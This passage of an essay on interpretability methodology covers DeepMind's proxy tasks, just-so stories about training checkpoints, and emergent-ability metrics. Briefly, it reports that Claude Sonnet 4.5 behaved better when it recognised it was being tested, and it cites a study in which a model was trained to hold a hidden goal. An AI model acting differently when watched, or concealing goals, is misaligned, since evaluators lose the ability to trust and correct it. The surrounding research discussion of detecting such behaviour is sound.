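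Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term "mechanistic interpretability" for explanations that trace a chain of causes through real parts of a model and that evidence could prove wrong, as opposed to explanations by purpose. They also suggest that circuit efficiency, as Varma and colleagues use the idea, doesn't describe something real in the network, though such ideas can be useful rules of thumb. Whether it is real is debatable, since researchers can measure the size of a circuit's weights, and the theory predicted ungrokking before anyone had reported it.

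Their definition sets the boundaries of a field and doesn't imply that other explanations are worthless. They also say the best explanation depends on its purpose. A rough one may be enough to steer a model, while a guarantee about the model's behaviour requires more precision. By the same reasoning, someone who wants to train a better model may need an explanation that includes training.

### Judging explanations by their use

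Google DeepMind's interpretability team judges its work mainly by its usefulness. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team explains why it stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now measures progress toward a larger safety goal with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models.

One of the team's examples is a test of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at noticing when it was being tested. Anthropic researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need to know why training had produced the awareness to do this, though they might if they wanted to prevent it in the next model.

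The team changed its approach partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations from a few features. In hindsight, the researchers could not say what a somewhat smaller reconstruction error meant. They learned more by testing a prediction, which proved mostly false, that a classifier built on a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data.

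The team acknowledges that Goodhart's law applies to proxy tasks too. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score on a benchmark but miss real deception. The team recommends regularly looking for ways a method could do well on a proxy without achieving the goal, and replacing the proxy when this happens.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that this isn't enough, because in practice researchers who pursue both understanding and a metric end up pursuing only the metric. A commenter on the DeepMind post makes the related point that people who choose projects for their foreseeable impact may miss the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how theirs would be used. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should do open-ended work, but thinks too many already prefer it.

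The criticism is less convincing when the proxy task is a test of understanding. In one study the team cites, researchers used extra training to give a model a hidden goal and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. The researchers who had trained the model knew the goal, so they could check the answers against it instead of scoring them by fit alone. So one of the pragmatic approach's best tests depends on knowing what the training was, even though the approach doesn't require an account of training.

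The team also lets researchers explore first and then choose a proxy task to suit what they found. This is riskier, because someone who tries ten tasks and reports the one that worked has selected for a good score, just like someone who searches through circuits. Repeating the test on a task chosen in advance would remove much of the advantage gained from selection.

### When the account of training is the just-so story

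In The Gradient, Saphra compares explanations that ignore training to just-so stories such as "How the Leopard Got His Spots". The same objection applies to accounts of training, because researchers can also make up a plausible story about a series of checkpoints.

One danger is coincidence. Suppose a run has 15 checkpoints, and an ability jumps in one of the 14 intervals between them. If an unrelated structure forms in a random interval, the chance that it is the same one is 1 in 14, or about 7%. But if researchers track 20 unrelated structures, the chance that at least one coincides with the jump is

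1 − (13/14)^20 ≈ 0.77

A graph of a structure and an ability emerging together during training can look convincing even when the timing is a coincidence. Saving more checkpoints, naming the structure in advance and repeating the run all make such coincidences less likely. Even if the two emerge together in every run, they could have a common cause. For example, repetitive text encourages both induction heads and other ways of using context. Ruling out a common cause takes an intervention, but the regularisers that researchers used to suppress structures had side effects.

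Researchers can also choose a measure of progress after they know the result. Restricted loss, for example, can only show progress towards the circuit that the network ended up using.

Research on the Pythia models shows how hard this is to avoid. The researchers predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise text it read later in training. In their first experiments, the order seemed to make no difference, but later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction. Biderman and colleagues present this as an example of good practice because the researchers stated their hypothesis first and refined their methods instead of giving up. However, researchers who kept changing a method until it gave the expected answer could report the same sequence of events. The finding is more credible because it held across several models.

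A jump can also come from how researchers score an ability. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that this explains many abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. The same reasoning applies to checkpoints. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p^10.

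| Probability of getting each token right | Score for complete answers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 82% |

The model improves steadily on single tokens, but its score on complete answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A researcher looking for the circuit that formed at the jump would be trying to explain an event that never happened inside the network. The jump still matters to someone who needs complete answers.

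This objection doesn't explain every jump. In the BERT experiments, the jumps remained when Chen and colleagues used continuous measures. In grokking, the loss on new examples, which is also a continuous measure, drops sharply. Smooth curves can also hide jumps, so the shape of a single curve is weak evidence about what changed inside a network.

### Which claims need which evidence

These weaknesses are a reason to demand better evidence from training, but they don't make the finished network a better source for claims about how a circuit formed. The evidence required depends on the claim.

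| Claim | Is the finished network enough? | What evidence from training adds |
|---|---|---|
| How the network computes an output | Yes, if researchers intervene on its internal parts | Clues when several explanations pass the same tests |
| How it will behave on new inputs | Yes, for the kinds of input that researchers can test | Hints about which other inputs to test |
| What retraining would produce | No | Essential: results from other runs |
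| What a structure contributes now | Yes | Little |
| Why training produced the structure | No | Essential: runs in which the supposed reason is absent |

The training history that produced a network's weights can't affect whether a description of the network's computation is correct. Researchers can still use checkpoints saved during training to decide which of two descriptions to test first, but a direct test on the finished network outweighs any evidence from the checkpoints.

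Behaviour on new inputs also depends only on the finished weights, but nobody can try every input. Biderman and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on inputs where the proposed mechanism and simpler shortcuts give different answers. The training data can help find such inputs. In the bracket experiment, counting brackets and checking their nesting gave the same answer on every training string, and anyone who knew this could test strings where the answers differed. A researcher with only the finished model would have had to think of such strings without that clue.

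The meaning of a claim about retraining depends on which runs it covers. Biderman and colleagues point out that asking which training examples are responsible for a behaviour could mean asking what would usually happen if developers shuffled the data and trained again, or how each example affected this particular model. Researchers often confuse the two questions. The answers can differ because examples used late in training influence a model more. An example near the end of the run might matter a great deal to this model but very little on average across shuffled runs.

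Predicting the result of training doesn't always require an explanation, though. In one study, partly trained checkpoints of a model gave better predictions of how much the finished version would memorise than smaller, fully trained models did. Developers could use these predictions to change the data before training ends, even without knowing why the model memorises some texts and not others.

Claims about what a structure is "for" are the easiest to misread, because "for" has the same two meanings as "function". Saphra jokes that even ancient people could see the purpose of many organs: eyes see, hearts pump blood, and brains are refrigerators. Aristotle did think the brain cooled the blood. Physiologists could correct him by studying living brains, without knowing how brains evolved, but biologists had to study evolution to explain why animals have brains at all.
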